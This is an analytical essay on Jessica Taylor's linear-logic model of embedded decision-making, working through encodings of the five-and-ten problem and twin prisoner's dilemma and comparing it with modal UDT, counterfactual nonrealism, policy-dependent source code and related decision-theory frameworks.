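The following encoding uses the same parts as Taylor's model but is not hers. M is the agent's program and N is the twin's. "C" and "D" stand for cooperating and defecting, and Claim is the right to collect one payoff.

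```
Cooperate :  Start ⊸ Claim ⊗ !ICooperated
Defect    :  Start ⊸ Claim ⊗ !IDefected
MachineC  :  !ICooperated ⊸ !Ret(M, "C")
MachineD  :  !IDefected ⊸ !Ret(M, "D")
TwinC     :  !Ret(M, "C") ⊸ !Ret(N, "C")
TwinD     :  !Ret(M, "D") ⊸ !Ret(N, "D")
PayCC     :  Claim ⊗ !Ret(M, "C") ⊗ !Ret(N, "C") ⊸ End ⊗ $10
PayCD     :  Claim ⊗ !Ret(M, "C") ⊗ !Ret(N, "D") ⊸ End ⊗ $0
PayDC     :  Claim ⊗ !Ret(M, "D") ⊗ !Ret(N, "C") ⊸ End ⊗ $11
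PayDD     :  Claim ⊗ !Ret(M, "D") ⊗ !Ret(N, "D") ⊸ End ⊗ $1
```

All ten rules are reusable. If the agent cooperates, the derivation runs as follows.

1. Cooperate exchanges Start for Claim ⊗ !ICooperated.
2. MachineC exchanges the token for !Ret(M, "C").
3. The agent copies this fact.
4. TwinC exchanges one copy for !Ret(N, "C").
5. PayCC exchanges the Claim, the other copy and the fact about the twin for End ⊗ $10.

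If the agent defects, the same steps lead through TwinD and PayDD to End ⊗ $1. The agent cannot prove that it gets 11, because PayDC requires both Ret(M, "D") and Ret(N, "C"). It would have to defect to get the first and cooperate to get the second, which would take two Starts. The agent therefore compares 10 with 1 and cooperates.

The agent's choice depends on the two Twin rules. If a fixed fact about N replaced them, the agent would defect, since 11 is more than 10 and 1 is more than 0. This is the usual argument for defecting, which holds the other player's action constant. If the agent had the Twin rules and was also assured in advance that its twin cooperates, it would be in the same position as the agent in Taylor's appendix. Defecting would imply that N returns two different answers, and the agent would defect to get a large payoff that doesn't exist.

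The encoding assumes the Twin rules. An actual agent would have to establish them by comparing programs, and the logic doesn't help with that. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) tackle a harder case than the twin, in which programs read each other's source code. They use provability logic to build agents that can cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Commenters on Slepnev's post about the halting oracle considered identical programs with identical payoffs trivial, but found unequal payoffs very difficult.

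### Using one fact in two places

A commenter on Taylor's post asked what she could do with linear logic that she could not do without it. The commenter saw spurious counterfactuals as the main point of the five-and-ten problem, and her solution to them was already known. They also suspected that linear logic might be a hindrance, and used Newcomb's problem to explain why.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers the agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. To work out what it will get, the agent must use its program's output twice, once for Omega's prediction and once for its own choice. It could not do both if it could use the fact "my program outputs 'one-box'" only once.

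The twin case has the same structure, and the agent handles it by copying Ret(M, "C") in step 3. Without the !, TwinC would use up the only copy, leaving none for PayCC, and the agent would have a Claim it couldn't collect. The commenter was right about single-use facts but also noted that Taylor's proposal avoids the problem by treating program outputs as classical.

The drawback of this solution is that Taylor's model can't block troublesome self-referential reasoning by using up the chosen action, because only the opportunity to act is a single-use resource. The commenter had heard of more radical proposals that would block it that way.

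Taylor replied that the five-and-ten problem is hard even without spurious counterfactuals, partly because conditioning on an action with probability zero gives 0/0. Causal decision theory has a different difficulty, because asking what would happen if one intervened to change the action can mean supposing something physically impossible. In a later exchange, she imagined a demon that destroys the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. Nothing ever does, so the demon should make no difference to the choice. But an agent that evaluates taking the other bill by imagining a violation would have to count the end of the universe among the results.

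### Comparison with modal UDT

Taylor's reply also lists advantages over modal UDT, a version of proof-based UDT written in provability logic. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that provably implies the outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that one of the actions yields 10 dollars, and such a proof exists for taking the 10. If the agent found a proof that taking the 5 yields 10 dollars, it would take the 5 and receive 5, so the theory would have proved something false. Starting with the best outcome therefore serves the same purpose as playing chicken.

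Taylor claims as an advantage that her model doesn't require an infinite proof search. This is true of her examples, where each Start allows only two actions and the agent soon runs out of things to try. But linear logic doesn't make searching easy in general. Kanovich (1992), in *Horn programming in linear logic is NP-complete*, shows that deciding what is provable in even a very small fragment of the logic is NP-complete, that is, among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

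Larger fragments are harder to decide. Kanovich and Vauzeilles (2002), in *The classical AI planning problems in the mirror of Horn linear logic*, describe planning in propositional Horn linear logic. They note that this logic is undecidable, so no procedure can always determine whether a plan exists, but they prove that planning is decidable for a fairly wide class of robot systems. The problem is complete for exponential time if actions can have nondeterministic effects. It needs only polynomial memory if all actions are deterministic, and polynomial time if the vocabulary is fixed and finite. The fragment with tensor, linear implication and reusable propositions covers Taylor's rules apart from the zero. Whether it is decidable was still an open question in 2019, when Straßburger, in *On the Decision Problem for MELL*, found a serious mistake in an attempted proof.

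These results matter because the agent wants the highest payoff. It needs only one proof to know that it can get 10 dollars, but it must finish the search to know that it can't get more. If the agent also reasons about M in arithmetic, the search may never end. Modal UDT is easier to compute than its definition suggests. Provability logic has an efficient procedure for checking whether a sentence is true, and researchers have used it to write a program that computes what modal UDT does in a given problem.

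Taylor's claim that her model handles decisions with several steps more elegantly than modal UDT is better supported, because *Generating Plans in Linear Logic* matches proofs with sequences of actions, while modal UDT picks a single action from a list. This advantage is smaller if the agent consults the same program at every step, since her model with M covers only a single choice.

Her model also works for an agent that doesn't know its source code. Without the Machine rules, the agent still takes the 10. Taylor acknowledges that such an agent can't take account of connections that run through its code. In the twin encoding, it could never derive a fact about N, so it could never prove that it gets paid.

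Taylor's last argument is philosophical. She asks why an agent should search for ordinary implications when each step of her own derivation can be read naturally as an action or as something the agent learns by acting. This makes the model easier to interpret, but it doesn't make every proof trustworthy. An agent that knows its output too early can still prove Start ⊸ End ⊗ $1,000,000 using rules that each make sense on their own.

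## What the model says about the option not taken

In each of the four cases, the agent can write a proof for either option but can carry out only one. Taylor concludes that, within the logic, there can't be both a fact about what happens if the agent takes the 5 and a fact about what happens if it takes the 10, because each would need the same Start. Taylor also concludes that the proof system (the rules for building proofs) still allows both proofs, so one can reason about that system and conclude that running TakeFive yields 5 dollars, running TakeTen yields 10, and only one of them will run.

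Taylor reconciles the two by treating the logic as being about the territory and the proof system as the map. The map can leave two actions open, even though the agent will take only one, because the agent can't use the fact that its source code is M until it has acted. If it could use that fact earlier, it might be able to rule out one of the actions.

### Whether the reading settles the question

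The distinction between logic and proof system is less sharp than this suggests. The two rules are propositions of linear logic, and the agent has both at once. In the model without a program, Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 is still provable after the agent has taken the $10. The agent only lacks another Start to use with it. Similarly, a vending machine still offers a gumball for a dollar after the customer has spent the dollar on a candy bar.

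Someone who believes there are facts about what the spent dollar would have bought will say that standing offer amounts to one. Taylor will disagree, but the derivations are the same on either view.

Adding the program helps Taylor's case, through a derivation that is not in her post. Suppose the agent has taken the 10 and asks what a second Start would be worth.

1. It holds !Ret(M, "Ten") from its first action.
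2. TakeFive would exchange the second Start for End ⊗ $5 ⊗ !ITookFive.
3. MachineFive would exchange the token for !Ret(M, "Five").
4. M cannot return two answers, so the two facts yield 0, and from 0 the agent can derive any sum.

Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 is still provable, but so is Start ⊸ End ⊗ $1,000,000. TakeFive led only to 5 dollars before the agent acted, but it now leads to everything, so it no longer gives any useful information about the bill the agent didn't take.

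The model therefore gives a precise account of when the agent can reason about both bills, but it doesn't explain why taking the 5 would yield 5 dollars, because TakeFive is assumed rather than derived from a description of the bills, the agent's hand and the program. Taylor mostly claims that the formalism adds precision. She says it shows exactly in what sense counterfactuals do and don't exist, and that this makes her more confident in a view she had already described informally.

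### Starting from the agent

Taylor had developed that view in three earlier posts. She starts with an agent that can observe and act, then defines consequences, and finally physical laws, by what such an agent could show to be false. This reverses a common order of explanation, in which physics determines what an action would lead to, and an agent is something that chooses actions for their consequences.

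The agent can falsify "I will take the 10" by taking the 5, so the statement can't be a law for that agent. "I will do whatever the function f returns" can't be a law either if the agent can compute f, because it can then do something else. The agent can test "if I take the 10, I will get 10 dollars" by taking the 10 and looking at what it gets, but it can't falsify the statement at will. It can test claims about other objects in a similar way, for example by striking a match to see whether it lights.

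The agent can also form the hypothesis "I effectively run on C", where C is a computer. The hypothesis is false if the agent could follow some policy that would make its observations or actions differ from C's at some point. The agent can't refute the hypothesis by simulating C step by step and doing the opposite because, as with M, the simulation can't show what C does before the agent acts.

A much faster computer could run a copy of C and send the agent the result in advance. But what C does may depend on the message, so the faster computer would have to choose the message before computing C's response to it. If the agent always does the opposite of what the message predicts, no prediction of its action can be true.

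MachineFive and MachineTen express a simpler form of this hypothesis in linear logic. They tie one action to one output, whereas the original covers everything the agent sees and does under every policy it might adopt, and also allows one agent to run on several computers at once.

### Choosing by what one's beliefs imply

In the next post, Taylor turns this account into a method of choice called *subjective implication decision theory*. The agent works out how much reward its beliefs imply each policy will bring, and follows the policy with the most. With the two bills, the agent believes that C selects whatever the agent selects, and that the bill C selects will be in hand shortly afterward. These beliefs imply that selecting the 10 brings 10 dollars. In Newcomb's problem, the agent believes that the predictor filled the large box if and only if the agent will take only that box, so it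 takes only that box.

The method runs into trouble with *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 1,000,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying means losing 10 dollars and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Before the flip, it would have preferred to be an agent that pays:

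½ × (−10) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,995 dollars

Refusing is worth 0 at that point, so the agent makes a plan that it abandons as soon as the coin lands heads. Taylor suspected the problem came from treating an agent as having a single line of observations and actions, but she didn't develop an alternative. She later added a note that the method also produces spurious counterfactuals unless the agent plays chicken.

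### Two replacements for logical counterfactuals

In the third post, Taylor argues against logical counterfactuals. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it simulates "A" and finds that "A" returns X in that situation, yet it remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. To maintain that it could have, it must imagine a world in which "A" returns Y, which is contradictory because "A" returns X. Taylor thinks no account of such worlds can succeed, because anyone who reasons about them for long enough will reach the contradiction. She offers two alternatives to logical counterfactuals.

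*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened had the robot taken Y. Before choosing, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could use conditionals about what would follow from each action to decide. They stop being useful once a later version of the robot, with more time to compute, knows that it could only have taken X. Every conditional about Y then becomes true only because its condition is false. The derivation with the second Start shows the same thing in linear logic.

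The main objection is relativism. Suppose a bystander with a faster computer has already run M and knows that it returns "Ten". For the bystander, both "if the agent takes the 5, it gets a million" and "if the agent takes the 5, it gets nothing" are true. The agent could still compare the bills sensibly, but the bystander can't use these conditionals to judge whether it chose well. Taylor calls this the problem of global accounting. She also conceded to a commenter that nonrealism probably needs agents to play chicken, and that this causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

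*Policy-dependent source code* keeps the fact but changes the program. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible series of observations, and one program can't produce two different policies. If the robot had followed a policy of taking Y, it would have had a different program, "B", and would not have seen "A" when it read its code. The world in which it takes Y is then consistent. The drawback is that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it would do afterwards, so one can no longer assume that observations depend only on earlier actions.

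A different choice also implies a different past. If the code is "B", the programmers wrote "B", so they must have been different, which in turn requires different initial conditions, different laws of physics or a different random event. A commenter objected that such worlds may be too different from the real one to guide a choice. Suppose an agent has repeatedly gone left for 10 dollars when going right would have paid 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite all this experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where going right pays 100. The agent would then go right to get 100 dollars, although going right pays only 5 in its own world.

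The commenter also described why the agent might never learn better. Some programs could have an exception built in, such as "go right if at least 10 turns have passed and at most a tenth of them went right". If some of the worlds containing such programs are very rich, the agent will have an incentive to act like one of them whenever it has gone left more than 90% of the time, so it would keep returning to the worse option. The commenter acknowledged guessing how the agent would reason, since Taylor had not specified a full procedure.

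Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a stranger consequence. If an agent built to maximize its reward turns right, one can suppose that it was maximizing something else or wasn't a maximizer. A logical counterfactual instead requires supposing that maximizing the original reward recommended turning right. This is a reason to find logical counterfactuals odd, but it doesn't show that an agent with policy-dependent source code would choose well. The commenter found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail.

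Another commenter, drawing on Judea Pearl's work on causal models, suggested keeping the change small by making the alternative program identical to "A" except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. She also agreed that in general nothing determines which alternative program to choose. Sometimes the choice doesn't affect the decision, but she thought a theoretical problem remained.

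### How Taylor's preference moved

Taylor held counterfactual nonrealism until shortly before the third post, in which she favoured policy-dependent source code. The linear-logic post moved her back towards nonrealism, though she was still not confident. She had become less worried about global accounting and more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

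Taylor's model suits nonrealism better than it suits policy-dependent source code. It keeps the program M fixed and leaves open which output the agent will make true, while policy-dependent source code would need a different program for each bill the agent could take. But the derivations don't address global accounting. The model contains one agent reasoning about its own choice and has no rule that a better-informed bystander could use to assess that choice. Something other than the model must have changed how much the problem worried Taylor.

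Taylor said, when asked sometime between about April and September 2024, that she still endorsed the linear-logic post. She thought policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had believed when she proposed it. She described the account that starts from the agent as a general framework that was underspecified or problematic in places and had led to more specific work, such as the linear-logic model. She also saw a resemblance to constructor theory, an approach to physics that states laws in terms of which transformations are possible.

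### How much a formalism can prove

The critic who thought almost any formalism would avoid the five-and-ten bug concluded that avoiding it is little evidence that a system represents counterfactuals correctly. The support would have to come from philosophical argument, and the critic thought Taylor's case against logical counterfactuals supplied more of that than the linear-logic post did. The model does achieve Taylor's stated aim of combining choices with a program that they match. But the critic is right that the map and territory reading still needs an argument, because someone who believes in facts about untaken options could accept every rule in the model.

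The critic already held a similar view, distinguishing raw reality from reality with counterfactuals added, and Taylor agreed that their positions were close. But Taylor was willing to say that an agent with several available actions in a sense believes in free will. The critic preferred to say that the agent models the situation as though it had free will, just as someone can round numbers to make a sum easier without believing that the numbers are whole. The critic's more cautious wording fits the linear-logic model, where having two usable rules shows only that the agent plans with two options.

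Their exchange was part of a discussion about whether counterfactuals are circular, meaning that they can be explained only by using other counterfactuals. Taylor's account relies on what an agent *could* falsify. The critic thought that science needs statements such as "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", but doesn't also need the claim that anyone could have run the experiment. Taylor saw little difference between the two. She argued that theories disagree only if they predict different things in some possible situation, and that finding that situation involves making choices. The critic saw this as one more reason to think that counterfactuals can't be explained without using other counterfactuals. Taylor's model is circular in the same way, because TakeFive and TakeTen already state what a Start could be exchanged for.

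### How much of embedded agency the model covers

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four overlapping problems: decision theory, models of a world larger than the agent, delegation to more capable successors, and conflict between an agent's parts. Taylor's model addresses the first. It lets an agent compare actions when its action is also the output of a program, and it can handle a twin of the agent if someone supplies the rules connecting the two programs.

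The model has no probabilities. Suppose the agent can have 10 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 30 dollars or nothing. Linear logic can express the gamble with ⊕, which represents a choice that someone else makes, but then the agent can't prove which amount it will get. An agent that maximizes guaranteed utility takes the 10 dollars, even if the gamble pays 30 dollars 99 times in 100. Likewise, the agent either has the fact that M returns "Ten" or doesn't, and it can't consider that output likely.

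The agent also observes nothing before it chooses. Counterfactual mugging, which Taylor doesn't try to encode, shows why adding observations would be hard. Suppose M takes the result of the coin flip as an input. An agent that sees tails gets the million only if M would return "Pay" on heads. In Taylor's model, the agent learns what M returns by acting, but an agent that sees tails will never act on heads, so it can't prove that it will get the million.

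The model could instead have the agent choose a whole policy before the flip. Choosing to pay would then immediately give it the fact about heads, but it would still refuse. The worst result of the paying policy is a loss of 10 dollars and the worst result of refusing is 0, so refusing has the higher guarantee. The agent would need both policies and probabilities to get the expected 499,995 dollars.

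The model is further from addressing the other problems of embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when an agent is smaller than its world, the possibilities it considers don't include the truth, but Taylor's agent starts with a short list of correct rules. The agent also can't rewrite M or build a successor, and M has no parts that could pursue goals of their own.

### Options the agent believes to be impossible

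Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, use probability to describe the agent's view of itself. They want a framework to include every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own actions (richness), and to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible (austerity).

Leonard Savage's classic framework of 1954 fails on both counts. It assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts. It also treats an act as any function from states of the world to consequences and makes the agent rank all of them, including "if it rains, there is a nuclear war, and if it doesn't, aliens attack". Herrmann and colleagues prefer a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which puts actions, events and beliefs about oneself into a single collection of propositions. Each proposition A in it, apart from the contradiction, has a probability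 above zero, and its expected utility is

U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

where v(A) is the value of A weighted by its probability. If the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of taking the 5, then v is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and U is 1 / 0.2 = 5 dollars. If it is certain that it will take the 10, taking the 5 drops out of the collection. The agent never has to divide zero by zero, but it also has nothing left to compare with the 10.

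Taylor's model doesn't satisfy austerity, which helps the agent when someone assures it that M returns "Five". Austerity would remove TakeTen, since the agent now considers that action impossible, and leave only TakeFive. The agent would then take the 5, making the assurance true. Taylor's agent keeps TakeTen as an option and gets the 10. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim to have solved embedded agency, and Herrmann thinks their framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control. Taylor's model assumes that control from the start by giving the agent two rules it can use.

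Whether the assured agent faces a decision problem depends on how we define the term. If a decision problem is an agent's beliefs at some moment together with its available actions, the assured agent faces one, since its beliefs before acting contain no contradiction. More recent work on updateless decision theory proposes a stricter definition, in which a decision problem is a function that takes a method of choosing and returns what happens and how good it is. With this definition, we can check whether the agent's beliefs match the world that results.

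The timid agent does what it is assured it will do, but Taylor's maximizing agent doesn't. The stricter definition therefore counts the timid agent's poor result against its method. It doesn't count the 5 dollars that the maximizing agent loses when it is falsely assured that it will take the 10, although a dishonest informant could still cause that loss.
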